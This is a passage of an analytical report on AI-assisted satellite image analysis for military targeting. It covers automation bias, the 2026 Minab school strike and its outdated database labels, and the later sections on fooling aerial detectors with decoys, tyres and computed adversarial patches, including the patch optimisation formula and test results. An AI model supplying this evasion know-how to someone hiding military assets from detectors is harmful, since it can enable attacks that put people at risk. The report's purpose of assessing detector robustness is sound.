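Another approach is to have the language model call a detector and base its answer on the result, which restores the boxes and scores. In *SQuID*, giving GPT-5 a segmentation tool, which outlines objects, raised its accuracy at counting vehicles from 18 to 51 per cent. But its accuracy across all the counting questions fell from 30 to 16 per cent, because the tool did worse on other objects, including buildings and aircraft. An agency would therefore need to know which objects each tool handles reliably.

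Errors from the tools a model uses also tend to reach its final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSure-Agent*, examined 1,229 runs in which GPT-4o or GPT-5 used tools to analyse overhead images. Depending on the benchmark, 23 to 41 per cent of the tasks that depended on a tool's result included a wrong result from a tool that had run normally. In 82 to 93 per cent of those cases, the error carried through to the final answer. Multiplying the rates shows that these errors alone led to a wrong answer in about 17 per cent of all tasks on the best benchmark and 35 per cent on the worst.

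In one of the researchers' examples, a tool measured the area of some small vehicles as 507 square metres because its outline included a swimming pool. To catch such errors, the researchers require each tool to return its working, such as the outline, and a separate step checks this against the image and the tool's past record on similar tasks. The check rejected the outline in this example, and a second attempt gave 34 square metres, which was within the accepted range. Across the three benchmarks, checking reduced the share of errors that reached the final answer by 21 to 26 percentage points.

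Developers can also train a model to abstain. VHM, a model for overhead images, was trained on deceptive questions and learned to decline when asked for the colour or position of an object that wasn't there. This ability doesn't seem to have carried over well to other tests. In *OmniEarth*, VHM scored only 26 per cent on the test of non-existent objects, well below every general model except GLM-4.6V, though the multiple-choice format may have put such a small model at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues report that their training data and prompts raised the share of answers free of hallucinations by up to 21.6 points.

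A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, so a refusal rate means little without the rate of wrong refusals. The rarity of the target also matters as much here as it does for detectors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a launcher, and an analyst asks the model where the launcher is in each image. The model correctly declines for 90 per cent of the images without a launcher and wrongly declines for 20 per cent of the images with one. It then gives 107 positions, 99 of them in images without a launcher.

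## How people rely on machine reads, and the Minab school strike

People who rely on machine-generated reads can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, they act on a false alarm, for example by reporting a lorry as a launcher because the software marked it as one. In an error of omission, they miss a real launcher because the software didn't mark it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own checks, can cause both.

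Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the two errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges and responded to events in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid announced something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they had been told that the gauges were reliable.

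The students could have avoided every one of these errors by looking at a gauge, but an analyst whose software chooses which images to open may have no similar way to check the software.

Experience helps, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly from an AI, and some of these grades were deliberately wrong.

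| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested grade was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a supervisor who saw only those cases couldn't have told which radiologists would notice a wrong one.

Working imagery analysts are harder to recruit for published experiments, and the best public data on expert image readers come from radiology. Analysts may well do worse than radiologists, because an analyst may never learn whether there was a launcher under the canvas, whereas a radiologist eventually learns from a biopsy whether a suspicious spot was cancer.

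In the largest experiment with a military task, Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants identified aircraft, then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, so that the researchers could see who would change their answer.

People's reliance on the AI's advice depended on the difficulty of the task, how the AI was described and how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make military staff more likely to accept a wrong read, though Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Knowing about AI is also different from knowing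 about aircraft, and the study provides little evidence about people who know a great deal about both.

### Rare targets and rare mistakes

People miss rare things even when they search without a machine. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. They missed 16 per cent when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they need more convincing before they say they have found something.

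In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in experts. They slipped mammograms with known results into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

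This matters for the launcher search described earlier, in which the software raised about 1,018 alarms and 18 were real. Fewer than one alarm in fifty was real, so an analyst reviewing them would also be searching for a rare target. If the analyst dismissed 30 per cent of the real alarms as false, the agency would lose about five launchers. The software had already missed two, so the agency would miss about seven of the 20 launchers in total, despite having images of them all.

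As software improves and nearly every alarm is real, false alarms become the rare thing an analyst has to spot. Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 alarms and misses false ones at the same rates as people missed tools in the luggage experiment. If half the alarms are false, the analyst misses 7 per cent of 500 and passes 35 as real. If 1 per cent are false, the analyst misses 30 per cent of 10 and passes three. Far fewer errors get through with the better software, but each false alarm is over four times as likely to get past the analyst, so human review gives less protection against the errors that remain.

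### Explanations, displayed confidence and time

Having software explain its answers may not stop people from trusting it too much. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this with people who judged the tone of reviews or answered logic questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. They didn't make the person and AI together more accurate than showing the AI's answer with its confidence. Many people seem to trust an answer because it comes with an explanation, even though they could use the explanation to check it.

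Showing a confidence score works somewhat better. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict whether somebody's income was above a certain level. Participants relied on the AI more when its stated confidence was higher, as they should. But their final answers didn't become more accurate, because people usually couldn't do better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure. An analyst who can see the original image, or ask for another one, can contribute more. The result also depends on confidence scores that match how often the AI is right. Most of the models that Lehmann and colleagues tested were overconfident under cloud, so showing their scores in those conditions would encourage people to accept wrong answers.

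Time pressure makes people more likely to rely on an AI's wrong predictions. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues varied how long people had to predict students' grades after seeing an AI's prediction. With more time, people were better at moving away from a wrong prediction. The paper suggests giving people extra time on the cases where the AI is least confident, which is sensible as long as the AI's confidence can be trusted.

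Software can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of doing this, such as making people decide before they saw the answer or making them wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did, but participants liked them less, and they most helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard. Commanders who bought software to save time are unlikely to welcome the added delay.

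The participants in all these experiments knew they were judging a machine's answer. That is much harder to know once the answer is in a database. The worst known case began with a record that was probably right when it was created.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, on land that had once belonged to it.

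Reported death tolls from the strike differ. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. An earlier Bloomberg article carried by the same paper, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), estimated nearly 200 dead, including 120 children. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports more than 165 dead. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, most of them children, according to The New York Times (2026).

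The site's conversion was visible from above. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink. The Washington Post's analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The Post adds that the school may still have had some affiliation with the IRGC navy. That might explain why someone would connect the school with the base, but it wouldn't make the school a naval facility.

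A person could have found the school using public sources. It had a website and a label on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible future targets in Iran also noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark in a digital intelligence tool. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and that the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. The Los Angeles Times article also mentions a New York Times report that an analyst had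 recognised the building as a probable school and told one other person.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies much of the military's basic data on foreign installations, still listed the building as a military target. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

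Targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that it did not show the school. But imagery that old would date from early 2019, and the same article describes a 2018 commercial image with bright walls, a football pitch and play markings. Either the official images were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it. New photographs would have solved only the first problem.

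### Instructions to check again

The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are expected to verify old DIA targeting data against images or data from NGA, and that Central Command's officers are responsible for checking what the agencies send them. The newspaper adds that these checks sometimes don't happen in the opening days of a war.

The doctrine also gives commanders the option of target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence behind each target, including any new images and any disagreement about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this step for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether the command used this optional procedure.

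Officials had also known for years that the database, MIDB, was unreliable. It dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In the mid-2010s, some of its targeting data on places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff spent more than a year updating the critical information on several thousand targets there. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that MIDB could not meet current needs. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised two months after the strike, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both targets and the list of places the military must not strike.

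The North Korean update took more than a year, while the planners of the Iran campaign had days. The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets in much less time than usual. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If staff had worked for three full days without a break, reviewing one target at a time, they would have had a little over four minutes for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 43 minutes per target, which is enough to look at a recent image if somebody has one and has a reason to look.

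In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before attacking. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. According to The New Indian Express, Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school.

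### Whether AI was at fault

Public reporting does not show that a computer vision detector mislabelled an image of the school as a naval facility. The label came from the database and probably dated from the years when the building was part of the base, as Just Security explains. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* likewise reports no evidence that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes, malfunctioned or chose the school on its own.

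The disagreement is about what happened after somebody entered the old label. Investigators looked at whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake, and in the first weeks officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that the probable cause was ordinary human error. Albergotti heard much the same from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose long in advance, while AI mostly helps with targets that move or that nobody has identified yet. They blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and examined the satellite photographs.

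Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information than a person and a simple internet search would have found the school. This is plausible if the software is asked to look for a school. It is less plausible if the software starts from the premise that the site is an IRGC facility, because the tests of vision-language models described earlier suggest that many models accept a false premise in a question.

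The normal procedure he describes also has a weakness that he doesn't pursue. Human reviewers look over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images of the site. Change detection would probably have been good at spotting a new wall and new entrances, but somebody has to be suspicious before anyone runs it. The reviewers at Minab had little reason to be suspicious, because they were working from the old information.

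Bloomberg's account of September 2026 gives AI a larger role. It relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal investigation. They described a "cascade of preventable failures" in which old intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts to civilian protection and over-reliance on AI played a part. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they said some Central Command staff leaned too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why the staff expected this.

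According to Hindustan Times, Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. This may be right in the narrow sense that, if nobody designed the software to look for old records, it worked as designed when it passed one on. But that doesn't answer the officials' complaint, which was about what staff believed the software did, and people can rely on a check that doesn't exist. This is an error of omission like the one in the flight simulation, because people took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. The students' aid did announce most events, though, while Central Command's staff may have been waiting for a warning that the software could never give.

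These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People failed to update the record, and reliance on software may explain why other people didn't check it. It is less clear whether they would have checked it without the software. Military planners trusted a wrong record in 1999, long before any of these systems existed, when the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. They assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people. But planning more than 1,000 strikes in a few days would have been much harder without such software, and with fewer targets, planners would have had more time for each.

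Some other claims about AI at Minab have weaker support. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an account in which Maven adopted the wrong classification and fed it into an automated process without verification. The copying is consistent with other reports, but The New Indian Express describes intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders who all reviewed the target afterwards. The Decoder writes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day from within the Maven Smart System. The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. A point of interest can later become a target, so the two accounts may differ partly in wording.

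All the sources inside the government are anonymous, and most have some stake in where the blame falls. A Central Command officer looks better if DIA's data was at fault, and officials at both agencies look better if the software was. The investigation's full report could settle some of this. According to Bloomberg's June article, the investigators submitted it in April, and Central Command was still reviewing it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that senators tried in June to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the report, and that a group led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded in July to have the findings within a week. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence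 review tied to the strike.

By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that the report would come out after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in the House and Senate would each force the Pentagon to give the report to Congress. No release has been reported since mid-October. Democrats plan broad investigations of the war when they take control of Congress in January, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*.

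Outside bodies have already reached judgements about the strike that do not depend on whether a person or a program failed to notice the playground. In March, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

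### How a read turns into a fact

The label on the school was probably correct once. Before the wall went up, an analyst could read the compound as a naval base from an image taken on a particular date.

Somebody then stored the read in a database as a short entry, such as "IRGC naval facility", which doesn't by itself show when it was true. It isn't publicly known whether MIDB held the date of the last image of this building, or whether the people who used the entry could see that date. Either way, they treated the entry as current.

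A stored read should lose credibility with age, even if nobody has reported a change. If the chance that a site changes its use in any one year is *c*, and the label had a probability *p* of being right at the start, then the probability that it is still right after *t* years is roughly

*p* × (1 − *c*)ᵗ

Suppose every label was correct at first, and only one site in 500 changes its use each year. After ten years, 98 per cent of the labels are still right, if we ignore the small chance that a wrong label becomes right. A list of 1,000 targets with labels of that age would contain about 20 mistakes. Most would probably be empty buildings or warehouses, but a few might be schools.

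Suppose five reviewers then check the labels, each with an independent one-in-two chance of noticing a wrong one. On average they would miss one wrong label in 32, so probably one or none of the 20 mistakes would remain. But if only the first reviewer looks at the site and the other four check that the target list matches the database, those four will catch none of the mistakes, because the list was copied from the database. About ten of the 20 would remain, each with five approvals.

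Something like this seems to have happened at Minab. The New Indian Express writes that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. Each reviewer could see that others had accepted it, and a later reader could easily mistake their agreement for corroboration. They had all accepted one old read, so the extra confirmations added almost no evidence, as with the two sensors that share a false alarm.

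The 2019 remark shows that the correction is also a read, and that it has to reach everyone the mistake reached. The old label was in the database people use to build target lists, so every new user received it automatically. The correction was in a tool those users had no reason to open. If adding labels to a database is easy but correcting them is hard, it will gradually fill with mistakes, even if analysts correctly read every image they look at.

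Machine-generated reads could make this problem worse, because other systems reuse NGA Maven's detections. CSIS describes analysts validating new detections, but that check does not catch errors in old detections that someone has already accepted. A false "launcher" label from a hazy image can enter a database as easily as a correct one, and a planner who finds it five years later may see only the label.

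Automation could also help, since software can recheck thousands of sites that no analyst has time for. Updating the North Korean targets took more than a year partly because staff had to collect and examine new images and other intelligence. A detector that compared each stored label with the latest picture could at least list sites that no longer look as they did. It would need the label, the old image and the new one in the same place, but the military's databases have failed to bring them together.

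### The checks that came afterwards

After the strike, Palantir built new tools for the Maven Smart System. According to a source quoted by Bloomberg, the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Central Command's staff reportedly thought the system already had very similar functions. In June the Pentagon also introduced its own AI project, similar to a check suggested by targeting experts in which software would compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. Nobody has published test results for either Palantir's tools or the Pentagon's project.

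The value of checking tools will depend first on which sources they use. A tool that compares an entry in MIDB with a copy of the same entry elsewhere will find a match even if the entry is wrong. At Minab, the useful evidence was in the 2019 remark, the recent satellite images, the school's website and the public map, all outside the targeting database. But many real schools have no website, and an adversary who knows about the check could put a false school on a public map to protect a real base.

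How people respond to the check matters just as much. Suppose human reviewers working alone would catch half of the 20 wrong labels in the list of 1,000 targets, leaving 10. A new automated check flags 80 per cent of the wrong labels and 5 per cent of the correct ones, so it raises 65 alarms, 16 of them justified. If people investigate all 65 properly and still review the other targets as carefully as before, they catch half of the four remaining mistakes and leave two.

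If they stop reviewing the targets that the software passes, all four remain, which is still fewer than 10. But if people relied completely on a check that caught only 40 per cent of the wrong labels, 12 would remain, two more than without the check. An agency therefore needs to know how many wrong labels the tool misses before it lets anyone skip reviewing the targets that the tool passes. It could find out by planting known mistakes in a practice list, including a few converted schools, and counting how many the tool misses.

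## Hiding and faking objects on the ground

None of the errors described so far needs an enemy. But an army that expects software to search the images first can cause the same errors on purpose. It can hide a real launcher so that the detector misses it, or build a fake one so that the detector raises a false alarm. It needs no access to anybody's computers, because it controls the ground that the satellite photographs. (Altering the image file and planting a hidden trigger in a model's training data are different attacks.)

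A disguise meant to fool only software can be crude. If software chooses which images analysts open, an aircraft that any analyst would recognise stays hidden as long as the software doesn't flag its image.

### Nets, decoys, paint and tyres

A camouflage net works against people and software because both rely on the outline and colours it covers, but it rarely hides everything. In Cuba, interpreters could still measure the missiles under their canvas. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) notes that nets can't easily conceal large objects such as aircraft or ships. Neither example shows how much a net lowers a modern detector's recall.

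Armies also use inflatable decoys against both kinds of reader. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an adversary's algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35 unless it also imitated a real aircraft's signature and pattern of life, as quoted in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). For example, a parked fighter gives off heat after a flight, and crews and fuel trucks visit it. Allvin's opinion is informed, but he cited no test. The War Zone reports that Ukraine has used decoys more than Russia has, but gives no figures for how many weapons they have diverted.

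Painted outlines are mainly meant to fool machines. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at its Engels-2 air base. It has also painted a silhouette of a submarine at a naval base, with a fake sail on top. A flat painting casts no shadow, and journalists using commercial satellite images recognized the bombers as paintings, so they don't fool people who look closely. It is not publicly known whether they have ever drawn a missile away from a real aircraft.

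In autumn 2023, satellite images showed tyres laid across the wings and bodies of bombers at Engels-2. The tyres might have been improvised armour against drones, but according to The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, crude Ukrainian drones had attacked the base earlier, when there was no sign of tyres. The tyres appeared around the time Ukraine acquired missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored ones. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that a layer of tyres could break up the infrared signature such missiles rely on.

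In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, described putting tires on the wings of a plane as a classic unclassified example of how to defeat recognition. With the tires on, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported this as official confirmation of what Russia was doing. That slightly overstates her remarks, since Business Insider notes that she did not specifically mention the Russian aircraft. She also gave no test results. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* says it is unclear whether the tires deter missiles.

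Even proof that the tyres confuse missiles would not show that they also confuse a detector like NGA Maven's. A missile's seeker has seconds to match an infrared view against a small library. A detector for satellite images usually works on visible light, from overhead, and may have been trained on thousands of examples. Tyres change how an aircraft looks in both infrared and visible light, so they could plausibly affect both systems, though perhaps to very different degrees.

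Moore was mainly concerned with how quickly the military could respond. Users can label images of aircraft with tyres on their wings and retrain the model, but if that takes six months, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. NGA intends GAMBLER to allow retraining in hours, which would shorten the delay, provided somebody notices that the model is failing to detect the aircraft.

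### How an adversarial patch works

Tyres are a guess at what will confuse a machine. For an adversarial patch, a computer works out the pattern by testing many small changes against a detector and keeping those that lower its score. In general form, it looks for the pattern *P* that makes this sum as small as possible:

average of *s*(*x*, *t*(*P*)) + *a* × *N*(*P*) + *b* × *V*(*P*)

Here *x* is an image of the scene, *t* is a random change to the pattern's angle, size or lighting, and *s* is the detector's highest score for any object in the image after the changed pattern is added. The computer averages *s* over many images and random changes. *N* is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, *V* is a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and *a* and *b* are the weights on the two penalties.

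The averaging is necessary because the attacker can't control the exact view, but it makes the pattern much less effective. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this on 24 simulated images of vehicles from above. When they computed a separate pattern for each image, with no limit on its colours, the model missed the vehicle in every image. A single pattern for all vehicles and views hid the vehicle in 58 per cent of the images, and a single pattern that also had to be printable did so in 42 per cent.

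A simple calculation shows why a computed pattern works much better than a random one. Suppose a detector's raw output for a tank is 3, which converts to a score of 0.95. A patch covers 100 pixels, and each pixel can push the raw output up or down by 0.05. With random colours, most of the pushes cancel out and the total is typically about 0.5, so the score stays above 0.9. If a computer chooses every colour to push the output down, the pushes total 5, so the raw output falls to −2 and the score to 0.12. In real networks, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, but many small effects can still add up in this way.

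None of this works on a person, who doesn't weigh the pixels as the network does. An analyst sees the tank's outline, shadow and tracks in the mud, along with a strange coloured rectangle on top that would, if anything, make them look more closely.

The attacker normally needs the detector itself, or a good copy, to work out how changing each pixel affects its output. Researchers call this white-box access. It is reasonable to assume an attacker has it if an agency uses a public model with little modification, but much less reasonable if the model is classified. An attacker without access has to build the pattern against a different model and hope it also works on the agency's.

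### The first printed patches

Adhikari and colleagues, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and several universities, proposed laying patches on large military equipment to hide it from detectors that search drone footage. A patch covering only a small part of an object could hide the whole object. They concluded that patches were a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. According to Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, that conclusion was premature because Adhikari and colleagues had only added the patches to images on a computer.

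Du and colleagues ran one of the first tests with printed patches filmed from above. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and filmed a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They computed the patterns against a car detector to which they had full access, using photographs of the same street and car park. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, so that a driver could park between them.

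Without patches, cars scored above 0.9. In the paper's examples, two cars with roof patches scored 0.32 and 0.40, and a car with strips around it scored 0.29. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed all three.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) gives fuller results. It describes the outdoor tests as its own, but the caption to its table of outdoor results credits Du and colleagues, and the sites, heights and patch sizes match those in their earlier trial. The paper is probably a new analysis of that trial, so it shouldn't be counted as a second one.

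In the side street, cars with a roof patch kept on average 20 to 34 per cent of their normal detection score. Strips on the ground worked less well, leaving 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in another. In the car park, cars with roof patches kept 21, 51 and 75 per cent in the three tests. A car that normally scores 0.9 would fall to between 0.18 and 0.31 with a roof patch in the street. At 75 per cent, it would score about 0.67 and the detector would still report it. Lowering the detection threshold would reveal some of the hidden cars.

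*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported a very different result. The researchers, mainly at RAND, an American research organisation, hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet. Some patches were on the Jeep and others lay beside its route. The patches were meant to act as decoys by producing false detections within their own area and drawing detections away from real objects nearby.

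The patches worked well in tests on a computer. One detector had a mean average precision of 0.45 on ordinary aerial images. A large patch reduced this to zero, while a patch of the same size that hadn't been computed to fool the detector reduced it only to 0.27. Once the patches were printed, Hartnett and colleagues couldn't find a single frame of drone video in which one worked as intended.

They looked for a simple mistake and didn't find one. The printed patches caused false detections in close-up phone photographs, and patches added digitally to the desert footage worked too. The most likely cause was size. One pattern came from satellite images in which it would have covered a square 48 metres wide, but the printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide. Even on a computer, resizing the patch or the image to 89.5 per cent removed the effect.

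Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the threat to overhead detectors may be overstated, but their experiment supports this only for patches made the way theirs were. Seven of their eight patterns were computed without random changes of size, angle or lighting, and the eighth with only changes of size. They also had limited resources and did not search systematically for settings that might have worked. Du and colleagues gave the attacker nearly every advantage: the exact detector, photographs of the exact place, and a patch printed at the size assumed in the computation. A real adversary would know its own base very well but probably not the detector, so its situation would fall somewhere between the two experiments.

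Hartnett and colleagues also raise a practical objection to patches, even ones that work. A plastic sheet would be enough to hide a stop sign from a self-driving car, without any computed pattern. Similarly, an army would only bother with a patch if it hid vehicles better than a cheap cover of the same size.

### How much the pattern adds

In their computer tests, Woo and Lee also tried patches of random colours, which allows that comparison. They placed each patch in images of the side street and measured the detector's average precision and how much the patch lowered its score for each car.

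| | Average precision | Reduction in score |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 56% | – |
| Random colours on the roof | 20% | 29% |
| Computed pattern on the roof | 6% | 73% |
| Random colours around the car | 27% | 21% |
| Computed pattern around the car | 7% | 86% |

Woo and Lee attribute the loss of performance mainly to the computed pattern. The scores support this, but average precision doesn't. On the roof, random colours alone account for 36 of the 50 points of average precision lost. A commander could do most of the same damage to the detector's output with any bright sheet.

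The strips around the car worked better than the roof patch in computer tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest this is because a strip must lie in the right place relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. That sounds right, but the computer results come from Woo and Lee's own patterns and the outdoor results apparently come from earlier ones, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much printing weakens a pattern.

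They also simulated weather, choosing one of seven conditions at random for each image, including fog, rain, snow and no change. The weather alone reduced average precision from 56 to 34 per cent. It weakened the patches only slightly. The roof pattern cut scores by 64 per cent instead of 73, and the strips by 78 instead of 86. The paper gives no separate figure for fog, so it provides little evidence about haze, which fades the car as well as the patch.

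Including weather in the computation made the attack stronger as measured by average precision, which was lower for every layout Woo and Lee tried. They conclude that including it weakens the patch, because scores fell less. This makes it less clear than they claim that an attacker should leave weather out.

### Printers, distance and unknown models

The September 2026 study by Shrestha and colleagues deals more directly with printing. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46 per cent less saturated than requested. They then computed two sets of patches with identical settings, except that one set could use only colours their printer had produced. They tested the patches on three vehicles in a simulated city, seen in 2,534 views.

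Surprisingly, the duller colours didn't consistently make the patches less effective. Over three runs each, the printable patches worked better against three of six models that label every pixel of an image. They worked worse against a model that takes its target from a text description, and against two of four object detectors. The effect also varied a lot with hue among palettes that had the same number of colours and nearly the same brightness and saturation. Shrestha and colleagues tested and rejected two explanations for this, and left the question open.

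Other physical limits matter more. In a separate test with a smaller patch, the pattern had to be coarse enough for the camera to resolve, fairly smooth, limited to certain colours, and close to a plausible decal design. Together these requirements cut the patch's success rate against one model from 4.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Distance also weakened the patches sharply. Success here means that a model which found the vehicle without a patch no longer found it with one. Looking almost straight down, the printable patch succeeded against SegFormer-B0, a model used to compute it, at these rates:

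| Height of the camera | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Across all heights, success also fell with viewing angle, from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

For models that the attacker hadn't seen, Shrestha and colleagues compared the patch with an ordinary decal of the same size. These figures are from one run:

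| Model | Did the attacker have it? | Computed patch | Ordinary decal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 (labels pixels) | yes | 13% | 0% | 13 points |
| SegFormer-B2 (labels pixels) | no | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| DeepLabv3 (labels pixels) | no | 77% | 17% | 60 points |
| RetinaNet (detector) | yes | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
| FCOS (detector) | no | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

The patch had little effect on any of the four detectors, including the one it was computed against. It did the most damage to DeepLabv3, which the attacker had never seen. An agency therefore can't assume that keeping its model secret will protect it, although most of the unseen models in this test resisted the patch. DeepLabv3 also missed the vehicle fairly often when it carried an ordinary decal, so the model may simply be easy to disrupt.

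Shrestha and colleagues then printed the patch, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched the simulated range of heights, and the patch succeeded in none of those 21. The paper gives 13.3 per cent as an upper bound on the true success rate. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would happen only one time in twenty. The simulated rate for similar views was 12.1 per cent, below that bound, so the test couldn't show that printing had weakened the patch.

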